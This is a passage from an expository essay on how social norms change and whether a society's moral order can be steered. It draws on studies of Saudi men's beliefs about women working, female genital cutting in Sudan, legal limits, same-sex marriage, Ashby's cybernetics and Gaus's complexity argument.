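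The researchers' model correctly predicted the result in 23 of the 24 groups where only the incentives varied, but groups with the same threshold behaved quite differently once they had seen a poll. Predicting whether a real norm will survive would require knowing what people gain and lose by breaking it and what they expect others to do. The students' motives were also simpler than most people's. The experimenters used payments to determine which colour each student preferred, and nobody thought blue was the morally right choice.

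Charles Efferson (2021), in *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy*, says that tipping points may not exist where people have built their identities around opposite sides of a question. During the pandemic, some people saw wearing a mask as part of their identity, and others saw refusing the same way. If refusers value being different from mask-wearers, a campaign that makes wearers more committed gives refusers another reason to refuse. By contrast, Sweden switched quickly to driving on the right because drivers wanted only to be on the same side as everyone else.

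### What Saudi men believed about other men

Unlike the students, people in ordinary life often don't know what their peers prefer. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied a case in Saudi Arabia where people were badly mistaken. Saudi husbands commonly have the final say over whether their wives take a job, and in a national survey of young married men in early 2018, only 4 per cent had a wife working outside the home.

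The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and grouped them into sessions of thirty men from the same area. On average, each man knew half of the others in his session. In an anonymous questionnaire, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid the men to guess how many in their session had agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low. The researchers told a random half of the men the true number. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. About 32 per cent of the men who had learned the true number chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of those who had not, and the whole increase came from men who had guessed too low.

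When the researchers telephoned three to five months later, 16 per cent of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the others. About 6 per cent of the informed men and 1 per cent of the others said their wives had been interviewed for one. Slightly more of the informed men's wives had a job, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The informed men still believed more of their neighbours supported women working.

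Some men may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To check this, the researchers asked half of about 1,500 men in a national survey only how many statements on a list they agreed with, not which ones. By comparing answers for lists with and without the statement about women's work, they estimated how many men agreed with it without any man having to admit it. The estimate was 80 per cent, close to the 82 per cent who agreed when asked directly. In another survey, men who often discussed the subject with friends and relatives misjudged other men's views only slightly, while those who hardly ever discussed it misjudged them by a lot.

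The result also held when a company was hiring. A Saudi survey firm offered about 300 women a day's work, either telephoning from home or, for 20 per cent more pay, interviewing people in shopping malls. Of the women who were told nothing extra, 18 per cent chose the malls, compared with 33 per cent of those told before the offer that 82 per cent of young married men supported women's work outside the home.

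Correcting a belief about others therefore changed what people did. The study doesn't show whether it also changed what they thought right, because the researchers didn't ask the men for their own opinions again. Most had supported women's work from the start, so few needed persuading. Among the 65 who had opposed it, the informed men also signed their wives up more often, but the group was too small to support a conclusion. The Saudi government was also encouraging women to work at the time, and it lifted the ban on women driving in 2018, so the men were acting in line with state policy.

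The talk *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, which largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women's employment. But the students' answers followed a markedly different pattern on questions about how a mother's job affects her family. Someone can think that women should be allowed to work and still think that a good mother stays at home, so agreement with the researchers' statement may be weaker evidence of the norm than it seems.

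Telling people how much support a change has works only when they underestimate that support. *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (Bursztyn et al., 2023) surveyed 60 countries and found that people generally underestimated support for women's right to work outside the home. In countries where men and women are more equal, however, people overestimated support for giving women priority in hiring for leadership positions. A campaign that corrected this overestimate would probably weaken the policy it was meant to help. *Social norm change*, the introduction to a collection of studies on deliberate norm change, also warns that norm-based interventions can backfire.

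### Female genital cutting in Sudan

Aid organisations have spent millions of dollars a year trying to get communities to abandon female genital cutting, the removal or injury of part of a girl's genitals for no medical reason. It can cause infection, infertility or death. Many of the programmes rest on the political scientist Gerry Mackie's argument that parents have their daughters cut because other families expect it of a bride. If he is right, a family that stops alone puts its daughters' marriage prospects at risk, but enough families could stop together. Aid workers therefore persuade families one at a time, then hold a public celebration where the families all declare that they have given up cutting.

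Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015), in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, tested this reasoning. In a manuscript with the title *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, Efferson and colleagues set it out as a simple game. A marriage is worth *b* to a family and cutting a daughter costs *c*, which is less than *b*. Families that cut will only marry into other families that cut, and the rest will only marry each other. If a share *q* of families cut, a family that cuts can expect *qb* − *c*, and one that doesn't can expect (1 − *q*)*b*. Cutting is therefore the better choice only if

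*q* > (*b* + *c*)/2*b*

If marriage adds 10 to the payoff and cutting subtracts 2, for example, the tipping point is 60 per cent. Everyone ends up cutting if the rate starts above that point, and no one does if it starts below. Real communities should therefore have cutting rates near 100 per cent or near zero.

To find out, the researchers needed better evidence than parents' answers, because parents might say what they thought a visitor wanted to hear. In the Sudanese state of Gezira, parents usually have a daughter cut by the summer before she starts school. They almost always put henna on her feet then, and at no other time in her early childhood, and it stays on her toenails for weeks. In 2013 photographers photographed the feet of about 2,300 girls entering school in 45 communities, and doctors asked each girl during the usual medical examination whether she had been "purified", the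 local word for it. In one community every girl had been cut. In the other 44, families that cut their daughters lived alongside families that didn't, and there was no gap separating communities with high rates from those with low ones.

Different groups of families within a community might each have had their own norm. To look for signs of this, the researchers tested how quickly 2,260 adults associated pictures of cut and uncut girls with good or bad words. Two norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but there was only one. This test measures associations, which may differ from what a person would say is right if she thought about it. However, adults in communities with more cutting tended to have more favourable associations with cut girls.

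In a statement from the University of Zurich, Sonja Vogt concluded that a public declaration may only bring together families who were already inclined to stop. The others have private reasons for cutting that have little to do with being like their neighbours. *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia* also casts doubt on whether Mackie's account fits the community studied, and reports that public declarations have had mixed success.

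The Sudanese data are strong evidence against the simple game, but they don't show that families ignore one another. The game gives every family the same costs and benefits. If families differ, as the people in Granovetter's square do, a community can settle at a rate in between, with each family still taking account of what others do. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (Berger et al., 2021) makes the general point that models make tipping look too easy when they assume that everyone has the same preferences. In all 45 communities, some families said they would refuse a marriage over cutting, and others said they wouldn't. The other families in a Gezira village might still respond to a declaration, but there is little reason to expect a declaration to end cutting there. The Sudanese study can't settle how well declarations work because, as Efferson told the journalist Rasha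 Dewedar, it didn't test any interventions.

Opinion and practice can also differ. According to *The Saleema initiative in Sudan to abandon female genital mutilation*, an estimated 87 per cent of Sudanese women aged 15 to 49 had been cut, but 52 per cent of women thought the practice should stop. These figures come from an older survey, and they don't prove that women were continuing a practice they opposed, because the women had been cut as girls, when the decision was not theirs. For the next generation, the important figure is how many mothers who want the practice to end have their daughters cut anyway.

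### What a law can do to a norm

Hart thought that a statute might influence morality but was never certain to. This influence is hard to measure because legislatures tend to ban what people already dislike. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), in *Law and Norms*, avoided this problem by using laws that draw a line through conduct that differs only by degree, such as the legal limit on alcohol in a driver's blood. A driver just over the limit is hardly more dangerous than one just under it, so if people judge the two very differently, the law is probably the reason.

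The researchers gave 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China scenarios about legal limits, and found that the law affected the norm. Their explanation is that people care what others infer about their character, and someone who breaks a law, even slightly, may seem to care less about others. Participants were paid for correctly judging how appropriate others would find the conduct, so the study measured beliefs about other people's standards. A participant who thought a limit absurd could still say that most people would condemn breaking it. An earlier version, Lane and Nosenzo's *Law and Norms*, with about 800 participants, found that laws often but not always influenced norms, and that the strength of the effect varied by scenario. Because the method detects only a sudden change in judgments at the legal limit, it can't be used to determine whether a statute could change people's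 views on an issue like abortion, where many have already made up their minds.

A penalty can also weaken a norm. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini described the best-known case in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). For twenty weeks they observed ten day-care centres in Haifa, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents ten shekels for being more than ten minutes late, when a month's care cost 1,400. The number of late parents at these centres roughly doubled over the next few weeks. After the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, parents kept coming late just as often.

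The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and that the fine led them to see her time as something they could buy. But Gneezy and Rustichini recorded only late arrivals, not how parents felt, and they suggested another explanation. Parents may have feared some unknown consequence if they were late too often, until they learned from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. The fine damaged a norm if the first explanation is right, but only revealed how lenient the centres were if the second is. Both explanations fit the figures, and either would explain why removing the fine didn't help.

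Enforcement may depend on norms, because officials hear about many offences only if someone reports them. Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson model this in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (2017). They assume that people prefer to behave much like those they deal with, and that people who obey the law have a reason to report partners who break it. Suppose that fishing crews work in pairs and usually land 100 boxes each, and the government sets a limit of 90. Most crews comply and would report a partner who didn't, so breaking the limit is risky. Once 90 boxes is normal, a limit of 80 can work the same way. If the government instead goes straight from 100 to 40, many crews ignore the limit. Few are left to report them, so crews that might have obeyed ignore it too. Those who break the law may even fish more than before, because the partners who don't report them are mostly heavy fishers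 too.

The model implies that a law far from current practice may backfire and a series of small steps can achieve more. This result is theoretical and was not tested on data. It fits the history of smoking rules in many countries, which went from separate sections to full bans, but opinions about smoke were changing at the same time for other reasons.

### Same-sex marriage in the United States

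In 1961 Hart wrote of society's "common veto on homosexuality". Sex between men was then a crime in England and throughout the United States. In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that every state had to let same-sex couples marry. Thirty-five states already allowed it.

In their VoxEU summary, Andreoni and his co-authors treat the rise in support for same-sex marriage as a case of tipping. In 2013, while the Supreme Court was hearing two same-sex marriage cases, more than 15 million people replaced their social media pictures with a red equals sign. Each new picture made it a little less awkward for the next person to show support. Tipping explains well why public support grew so quickly, but private opinions had also been changing for years. In Gallup's polls, support for legal recognition of same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 60 per cent in May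 2015. Some people may have hidden their views from pollsters in 1996, but it is hard to believe that a third of the country did.

In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes* (2017), Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck studied what the ruling itself changed. In an experiment shortly before the decision, participants who read that a ruling in favour was likely thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, and they became more favourable themselves. The researchers also surveyed 1,063 people in five waves before and after the real ruling. After it, people believed that other Americans were more supportive, but their own attitudes stayed the same.

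Paluck had found much the same division in Rwanda, in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009). For a year, some communities listened to a radio soap opera about reconciliation and others to one about health. The reconciliation soap opera changed listeners' views of what was normal in matters such as marriage between groups and made them more willing to disagree openly, but their personal beliefs hardly changed.

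A much larger study seems to contradict the American result. In *Same-Sex Marriage Legalization Associated with Reduced Implicit and Explicit Antigay Bias* (2019), Eugene Ofosu and colleagues analysed about a million responses from visitors to a research website over twelve years. Bias against gay people was already declining before states legalised same-sex marriage, and it declined faster afterwards in states that legalised it before the Supreme Court's ruling. In the fifteen states that had not legalised it themselves, bias increased after the ruling.

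The two results may be compatible. If attitudes softened in some states and hardened in others, a national sample could show no change on average. Ofosu and colleagues also studied a much longer period and measured feelings about gay people, while Tankard and Paluck measured opinions about marriage as well. The state comparison is limited because states did not legalise at random, and those where opinion was already moving fastest were probably the most likely to act early. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* observes more generally that even when a law triggers a change, changing attitudes and social pressure have usually helped to bring the law about.

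The increase in the fifteen states is harder to explain this way, because the ruling came from outside and applied regardless of what their own legislatures wanted. It resembles the backlash in Acemoglu and Jackson's model, but in that model lawbreakers carry on because nobody reports them, whereas a voter in one of these states could resent the decision without breaking any law.

None of these studies isolates moral conviction, but another Gallup question, on whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable, comes close. The share of Americans who said yes rose from 40 per cent in 2001 to 71 per cent in 2022, then fell to 64 per cent by 2025. Support for legal recognition of same-sex marriage held up better, at 68 per cent in 2025, but among Republicans it fell from 55 per cent in 2022 to 41 per cent. Same-sex couples kept the right to marry throughout those three years, and in December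 2022 Congress passed the Respect for Marriage Act, which protects the recognition of their marriages.

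## Whether a whole moral order can be steered

Changing one norm leaves most of a society's other norms alone. A government or a movement might want to move the whole set of moral rules, with the laws and customs that go with them, towards something better and keep it there. Luhmann doubted that morality steers the rest of society, but whether anyone could steer morality is a separate question.

Cybernetics, the general study of control, explains some of what steering a moral order would require. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) described it as the art of steersmanship. It treats animals, machines and societies alike as systems that a regulator may keep within a desired range.

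### Twelve disturbances and three responses

Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety limits what a regulator can achieve with a given number of responses. Suppose someone spins the hour hand of a clock, it stops at one of the twelve hours, and a regulator then tries to bring it to 12. The regulator has three responses: leave the hand alone, push it forward four hours or push it forward eight. If the hand stops at 4, a push of eight hours brings it to 12. If it stops at 5, the regulator can only leave it there or move it to 9 or 1.

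By choosing well, the regulator can make sure that the hand always ends at 12, 1, 2 or 3, but it cannot do better than these four outcomes. Any one move sends different starting hours to different final hours, so three moves can bring at most three starting hours to the same place. In general,

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

and here 12/3 = 4. A regulator that wants a single outcome needs as many responses as there are disturbances. Ashby's own phrase, which the Cybernetics Society reproduces, was "only variety can destroy variety". In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958) he related the law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message.

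The law assumes that disturbances don't cancel out by themselves, but Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* argues that they sometimes do. A bacterium can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet this is usually enough to find food and escape poisons in quite a complex environment. Similarly, a clock hand on a spring that always pulled it back to 12 would need no regulator.

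For a moral order, the disturbances are all the ways in which people may wrong or provoke one another. Legislatures can't write a separate response to each, so they cope partly by ignoring differences. One rule against theft covers thousands of unlike thefts, some of which probably deserve different treatment. Ordinary people handle much of the rest by blaming, forgiving, gossiping about and avoiding one another, and together they have far more responses than any government. Unless people made most of the adjustments themselves, a central regulator with a few sanctions could at best hold a moral order within wide limits.

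### Does a good regulator need a model?

A regulator also needs a way to choose the right response. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed, in the title of a paper, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The best regulator of the clock hand, for example, leaves the hand alone at 12, 1, 2 and 3, pushes it eight hours from 4, 5, 6 and 7, and pushes it four hours from 8, 9, 10 and 11. Its moves are a crude model of the clock face that groups the twelve hours into three regions.

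They proved something narrower. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the theorem covers only the simplest of the best-performing regulators and assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem doesn't establish what the original paper's title claims. Suppose the clock's regulator could turn the hand a full circle, which has the same effect as leaving it alone. A regulator that chose between these two moves by tossing a coin would do as well as any other, but its moves would no longer map the clock face. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem relies on premises very unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

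Virgo and colleagues offer a replacement theorem. They start with a set of states that count as good, such as room temperatures between 19 and 25 °C. An agent is a good regulator if, from at least one starting point, it and its surroundings stay in that set indefinitely. An observer can then always interpret the agent as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as it senses more. These beliefs may be trivial, so the theorem also covers simple creatures and robots that do their jobs with no apparent model.

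People might therefore keep a moral order stable without anyone understanding it. Virgo and colleagues also stress that the observer decides which states count as good, because the physics of the agent doesn't determine that. Someone who wants to improve a society's morality still has to say what would be an improvement, and she can't derive that from the theory of regulation.

### Nine requirements for an ethical regulator

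Mick Ashby, the archivist of the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive, tried to add ethics to this theory. In *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* (2020) he pointed out that a "good" regulator may be good at its job and still do wrong. His ethical regulator theorem lists nine requisites that he claims are necessary and sufficient for a regulator to be both effective and ethical, whether it is a person, a machine or a government:

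1. Purpose: goals in a clear order of priority
2. Truth: reliable information about the past and present
3. Variety: a wide enough choice of actions
4. Predictability: a model that can forecast what actions will do
5. Intelligence: the ability to choose the best action
6. Influence: a way for the chosen action to affect the system
7. Ethics: rules in a clear order of priority
8. Integrity: protection against tampering and subversion
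9. Transparency: a record that can prove afterwards that the regulator kept to the rules

Variety comes from Ross Ashby's law and predictability from the good regulator theorem. A regulator that only has to be effective can do without ethics, integrity and transparency. Mick Ashby expresses its effectiveness as a product:

Effectiveness = Purpose × Truth × Variety × Predictability × Intelligence × Influence

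Each factor runs from 0 to 1. A regulator that scores 0.9 on all six has an effectiveness of about 0.53. If its information becomes unreliable and Truth falls to 0.1, its effectiveness drops to about 0.06, even if the other five factors stay at 0.9.

Ethical rules exclude some actions, so Ashby replaces Variety with (Variety − Ethics) in his formula for an ethical regulator's effectiveness. Suppose two politicians score 0.9 on every factor, but one refuses to lie or cheat, which lowers her variety from 0.9 to 0.6. Her effectiveness is then about 0.35, against 0.53 for her rival. These figures only illustrate the formula, since Ashby thinks nobody can calculate meaningful values. He thinks the formula captures a real advantage that liars and cheats have in politics and business.

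They may well have one, but the formula doesn't show it, because Ashby put the minus sign there himself. A regulator loses no effectiveness by giving up an option it didn't need. For example, a clock regulator works just as well if it may no longer turn the hand a full circle. An honest politician may also gain influence because voters trust her, which would raise another factor in the product. Ashby argues that influence sometimes matters more than variety. A gun gives a robber hardly any more options, but it makes the option he chooses work much better.

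Mick Ashby's proof is also not a proof in the mathematical sense, and his nine requisites are better described as a checklist. He argues that each requisite is necessary by asking whether a regulator could be effective or ethical without it, and suggests covering the requisites on a diagram one at a time with a thumb. He argues that the nine are sufficient because no system he has considered needed anything else. He admits that this claim is "easily refutable", since one counterexample would be enough, and says that he would then add a tenth requisite and reassert it. By contrast, the law of requisite variety, which *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* calls a very simple theorem of information theory, follows from counting, so no observation could overturn it.

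A checklist can still save lives. Ashby compares his checklist to a restaurant inspection, and in *How to Apply the Ethical Regulator Theorem to Crises* he gives questions for each requisite. One is whether other sources could make the regulator's information more reliable. Anyone who asked this about the Boeing 737 MAX 8 would have found that one of its flight-control systems relied on a single sensor to detect whether the aircraft was climbing too steeply. In October 2018 the sensor failed on a Lion Air flight, the system forced the nose down, and all 189 people on board died. Another 157 people died five months later when the system wrongly engaged on an Ethiopian Airlines flight.

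The list is much less useful for improving a moral order, because Ashby takes the ethics as given. He means the behaviour that a society's laws, regulations and customs define as acceptable. He concedes that a law-abiding machine might blindly obey evil laws such as those of Nazi Germany, but leaves lawmaking outside the theorem's scope. In *Problems with Abstract Observers and Advantages of a Model-Centric Paradigm* he equates an ethical regulator with a strictly law-abiding one, and says his use of "ethical behaviour" excludes ethical reasoning, questioning and discourse.

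On this definition, East Germany could have run an ethical border. It would have needed secure procedures, a complete record of every killing, and a clear published law ordering guards to shoot. Ashby writes in his guide to crises that the rules must include honesty and respect for human rights, but he gives no argument for this, and it fits badly with his refusal to treat ethics as a standard that holds across cultures. If a society's laws define its ethics, nobody in Alabama could have been right to call a valid segregation statute unethical. The theorem is about keeping to a moral code, and it leaves the choice of code to lawmakers.

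### Why reform may have no slope to climb

Lawmakers who knew exactly what moral order they wanted might still be unable to bring it about. In *What Might Democratic Self-Governance in a Complex Social World Look Like?*, the American political philosopher Gaus (2019) distinguishes changing a society's rules from governing it. A parliament can reliably change the rules, but it governs, in his sense, only if it can also reliably move the society closer to the results it wants. Gaus thought modern societies had become too complex for either voters or experts to do this.

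His first premise is that rules interact. The effect of a strict ban on squatting depends on a city's zoning laws, its care for homeless people, its mental health services and the state of its families. A reformer who knows what the ban did in one city can't assume it will do the same in another.

The second premise is that people react to the rules and to one another. Alf's decision affects Betty's, hers affects Charlie's, and his affects what Alf does next. Some of these reactions reinforce themselves, so a small early difference can decide the outcome. In the fifteenth century some clocks ran anticlockwise, including one in Florence cathedral. Once most people used clockwise clocks, everyone else had a reason to adopt them too.

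The third premise is that the things reformers want to improve, such as justice, peace and prosperity, depend on the overall pattern of what people do under all their rules, and nobody can work these out by adding up the effects of each rule. Gaus imagines three societies in which everyone obeys a moral rule against using religious arguments in debates about basic justice, yet the rule produces different moral relationships in each. In one, religious citizens withdraw from politics. In another, they stay active, with some misgivings. In the last, secular citizens take the rule as proof that religious arguments are worthless and become more contemptuous of believers.

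Gaus concludes that two nearly identical sets of rules can have very different results. To see why this matters, suppose a society has ten rules, each of which may be in force or not, so there are 1,024 possible sets. If the rules don't interact, a reformer can switch them one at a time, keep each change that helps, and reach the best set after ten trials. Now suppose they interact so strongly that similar sets are no closer in value than sets picked at random. Each set then has a 1 in 11 chance of being better than all ten sets that differ from it by one rule. So for about 93 of the 1,024 sets, any single change makes things worse, even though a much better set may exist.

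Gaus says there are no gradients to climb in a complex society. Someone in a cold room knows to turn the heating up until she is comfortable, but a government unhappy with the moral state of a complex society doesn't know which changes would improve it. People also respond to each intervention, so the effect of the next one may have changed by the time the government tries it.

Gaus took much of this from the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek, who called the overall pattern an "order of actions". Adam Smith had made a similar point in the eighteenth century when he compared society to a chessboard on which "every single piece has a principle of motion of its own". Hayek thought social science could still predict general patterns, such as a high level of conflict, but not the particular form the conflict would take.

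Hayek also thought inherited morality could be trusted even if nobody understood how it worked, because groups with better rules had flourished and displaced others. Gaus accepts that this competition was probably severe in the last ice age, but he doubts that it has much force now, because most societies are rich enough to get by with bad rules. His version of the argument therefore gives conservatives little support. He admits that much of the moral framework people live by may cause more problems than it solves.

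The weak point in Gaus's argument is its reliance on how strongly rules interact. He illustrates it with the extreme case, in which knowing how good one set of rules is doesn't help a reformer predict how good a similar set would be. He gives good reasons to expect some interaction, but he doesn't measure it in any real society. Many countries with very different laws and manners have banned smoking in restaurants, and waiters breathe less smoke in all of them. This suggests that even where rules interact, a reformer can sometimes predict that a change will be an improvement.

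### Breaking the problem up and trying things out

Gaus considers two ways reformers might get around the difficulty. The first is to divide the rules into groups that hardly affect one another, then improve each group separately. The economist Herbert Simon argued that complex systems must divide like this to evolve. For example, if every gain in an animal's speed altered all its other traits, the species could never improve step by step.

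Dividing the problem can make it much smaller. If each of twenty-five rules can be either in force or not, there are more than 33 million possible sets. If the rules fall into separate groups of ten, five and ten, a reformer has only 1,024 + 32 + 1,024 = 2,080 sets to compare. But that is still far more than any society could try. Gaus points out that natural selection works by letting most variants die, that it would be wrong to test social arrangements this way, and that there are too few societies to test so many anyway.

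He also expects human systems to become harder to divide into separate parts as they develop. The first jet engine had one moving part, and a modern one has more than 22,000 and depends on advances in alloys and computing. Gaus allows that engineers can still control it, because teams of experts know how it works. No team knows a society that well, and people, unlike engine parts, change their behaviour when they learn of a plan to redesign the system they belong to.

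People can sometimes divide a problem by agreeing to ignore certain effects. If everyone accepts that a woman's religion is her own business, her neighbours no longer count her conversion as a problem to solve, even if it upsets them. Gaus mentions this only in a note, but it suggests that some moral norms make the rest of the moral order easier to manage.

The other hope is that societies can learn from trials what they can't predict from theory, as John Stuart Mill, John Dewey and Karl Popper all thought. Gaus allows that experimenters could use their best method, the randomised controlled trial, but objects that it shows only what happened in one place at one time. Other causes may operate elsewhere, and people's reactions to the first trial may have changed the conditions for a second.

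This is a good reason for caution, but researchers can often find out why an intervention worked. Telling Saudi husbands how many other men supported women's employment changed what they did because most had underestimated that support. The message should work in other places where people make the same mistake and fail where they don't, and researchers can use a survey to check whether they do. Knowing this helps researchers predict results outside Riyadh, but it falls well short of giving them control over a whole society.

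The political theorists Jack Knight and James Johnson would have a democratic centre coordinate the experiments, monitor the results and keep reviewing its own performance. They follow Dewey, who said that each person knows best where the shoe pinches. Gaus answers that a shoe may pinch because it supports the arch, and that its wearer may not know it is saving her from crippling back pain. Voters who complain about a norm may also not know how it benefits them.

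That can happen, but people could use that reply to defend any norm, since it is always possible to imagine a hidden benefit. A Black traveller turned away by every hotel in town had strong evidence against segregation, even without a theory of how it affected the rest of Southern life. People who think a painful norm has hidden benefits should have to say what those benefits are.

### Narrow aims and local government

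Gaus allows that control is easier for people who care about only one result. Someone who wants to know only how a minimum wage affects employment may learn enough to act, though even here studies disagree about the size of the effect and sometimes its direction. But when people want several things at once, a measure that improves one disturbs the others, each correction needs further corrections, and these may undo the original gain.

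Most successful attempts to change a norm have had a narrow aim. The Swedish government wanted cars on the right-hand side of the road, and it could judge the change by whether drivers kept to the right without crashing. Such successes are compatible with Gaus's argument, and they are weak evidence that anyone could steer morality as a whole, because people want justice, freedom, peace and prosperity from it all at once.

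Legislators can also act without predicting the overall result. In Gaus's example, they may decide that racial discrimination is wrong in itself, forbid it and accept whatever follows. Congress could have outlawed segregated restaurants in 1964 on this ground alone, without claiming to know what American society would be like thirty years later. The complexity argument counts equally against reformers who promise a better society overall and opponents who predict that a reform will ruin society.

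Gaus's own proposal draws on Elinor and Vincent Ostrom's research into how people govern themselves. According to an essay on Gaus's work from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, the Ostroms found that communities could develop rules for managing shared resources such as fisheries and pastures, even though standard economic models predicted that users would ruin them. Gaus thinks such self-government works best when people agree that they have a problem, agree roughly on what would solve it, and would prefer almost any of the solutions to none.

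Fishers whose stocks are collapsing may be in this position. They disagree about many other things, but for the moment they care much more about the fish than about side effects, which makes the problem simple enough to handle. Under what Gaus calls polycentric governance, many such groups would form around different problems. Each would be just large enough to include the people who share the problem and have to help solve it, whether that is a neighbourhood or the whole world. Groups with similar problems could try different solutions and compare them.

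Everyone else still faces the side effects. If one village bans nets in its bay, its boats may fish in the next bay instead. As Gaus puts it, "Your solution is often simply part of my problem." The proposal also works poorly for some moral questions. People on opposite sides of the abortion debate don't share a problem to solve, because some object to the practice and others to the ban.

Groups that affect one another therefore need common rules about rights and harms. Gaus denies that anyone could design these rules to bring about a chosen kind of society. Following Hayek, he calls them purpose-independent, because people don't follow them as a means to a preferred social state and can't know what state they will produce. He nonetheless recommends rules that protect individual liberty, and he prefers rules that prohibit a few things to rules that list what is permitted. He argues that both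 kinds of rules he favors leave people free to adjust to one another and to explore.

This recommendation is itself a prediction about whole societies. Gaus could defend it as a prediction of a general pattern, which Hayek's view of social science allows. But then a reformer may make the same kind of claim, for example that societies with less corruption tend to be more cooperative. Gaus would need to explain why knowledge of general patterns can support liberal rules but not her reforms.

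Gaus's last book, *The Open Society and Its Complexities*, divides problem-solving between levels of society. According to the Niskanen Center's essay, he still thought that nobody could steer a society as a whole. Local groups would solve problems, and people in higher-level institutions would identify what worked and pass it on. Markets and democracy would help collect and spread this knowledge across society. The plan is attractive, but it requires solutions from one place to work in another, which Gaus had doubted when he discussed social experiments.

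### A simulation of growing populations

If no government has enough responses to regulate a moral order, much depends on whether ordinary people can. In a small community, someone who cheats her neighbours will soon meet them again. *Scalability of Morality* (Haghrah and Haghrah, 2026) simulates what happens to this kind of enforcement as a population grows.

Each agent in Haghrah and Haghrah's simulation has a probability of acting unethically, which starts between 0 and 0.3. In every round the agents pair off at random. Each agent keeps one list of those who have treated it well and another of those who have treated it badly, with room for 15 to 20 names on each. An agent that mistreats someone who already remembers it becomes much less inclined to act unethically. Haghrah and Haghrah tried populations from 10 to 1,000, with 20 runs of 20,000 rounds for each size.

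In populations of up to 50, the average probability of unethical behaviour settled at about 0.33 to 0.36. The probability rose with population size and passed 0.60 at 1,000 agents, where an agent's next partner remembers it only a few per cent of the time. Memories that could hold up to 50 names delayed the rise but did not prevent it. Haghrah and Haghrah conclude that moral enforcement fails as societies grow, leaving only the law, and that people then drift towards conduct that is unethical but legal.

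The simulation contains no laws and doesn't distinguish legal from illegal acts, but Haghrah and Haghrah say that law is represented in the functions that adjust each agent's behaviour to the population average. Under these functions, for seven-eighths of the agents, an unethical act towards a stranger encourages further ones while the average is below 0.5 and discourages them once it is above. The level at which misconduct stops rising probably depends heavily on that choice. In a separate test, they made half the agents suddenly much less ethical, and the average later settled between about 0.20 and 0.60, depending on the position and sharpness of the turning point. They did not use data from any real society to choose these settings.

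They also enlarged a population from 50 to 1,000 and shrank it again. They call moral decay irreversible in their abstract, but the results were mixed. The population ended up slightly less ethical than it had been at the same size earlier under some settings, but more ethical under others, such as when the least ethical agents left first.

The most important assumption is that the simulated agents are paired at random. They have no neighbours and never gossip. Even in a city of a million, people deal mainly with the same relatives, colleagues and shopkeepers, who also tell them about people they have never met. Haghrah and Haghrah leave to later work the question of whether close-knit groups within a large population could keep moral enforcement going.

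## Changing norms when people disagree about values

In many families, daughters have done most of the caring for ageing parents. Suppose people in one town come to expect sons to do as much. One resident calls this an improvement because it is fairer to women. Her neighbour thinks the town has lost something, because children who used to look after their parents out of devotion now count the hours. Each judges the change by a different value, and neither accepts that the other's value should decide whether it is an improvement.

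Anyone who calls a new norm better than the old one needs a standard for comparing them. If everyone concerned accepts the same standard, they only have to find out which norm meets it better. But if they disagree about the standard too, anyone who calls the change an improvement, even an outsider, is taking a side.

Some changes avoid this difficulty because they are improvements by every standard held in the town. A moral realist can also say that one of the residents is right even if neither can prove it. But the residents still have to live by some norm, and they need a way to settle on one without first assuming that either of them is right.

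### Facts, weights and meanings

Some disputes about norms are disagreements about facts. The neighbour may object to the new norm because she believes sons care for their parents badly. If she would drop her objection on learning that old people are just as healthy and content in their sons' care, a good survey could settle the dispute.

People can also agree on all the facts and still weigh their values differently. Both residents may care about fairness and devotion and understand them in the same way, but one would put up with a lot of unfairness for a little more devotion. They can find out what trade-offs each would accept, but that won't tell them whose weighting is right.

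People may also disagree about what a value means. Suppose three siblings agree that they should share the care of their mother fairly. The daughter who lives nearby thinks this means equal hours. Her brother, who works abroad, thinks it means each gives what they can, which in his case is money. Their younger sister points out that their mother paid for his education and for nobody else's. More information about hours, incomes and university fees won't help, because the siblings disagree about which of these facts make an arrangement fair.

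W. B. Gallie studied disputes like theirs in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). He imagined a bowling championship with no scores and no final. Each team has its own style, one relying on speed, another on direction and another on spin, and the champions are whichever team people think plays best. The season never ends, so supporters keep trying to win one another over. Gallie thought concepts such as art, democracy and social justice work this way. Each is a term of praise for something with several parts, people can reasonably rank the parts differently, and new circumstances can change what deserves the praise. The siblings' dispute therefore resembles a dispute about weights, except that they are weighing the parts of a single value.

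If people use a word so differently, they may be talking about different things, in which case they could choose separate words and stop arguing. Gallie answered that they all claim to carry on the achievement of the same model, such as a great team of the past. This answer works only where people share a model. Democrats may have one, but it is less clear that the siblings do.

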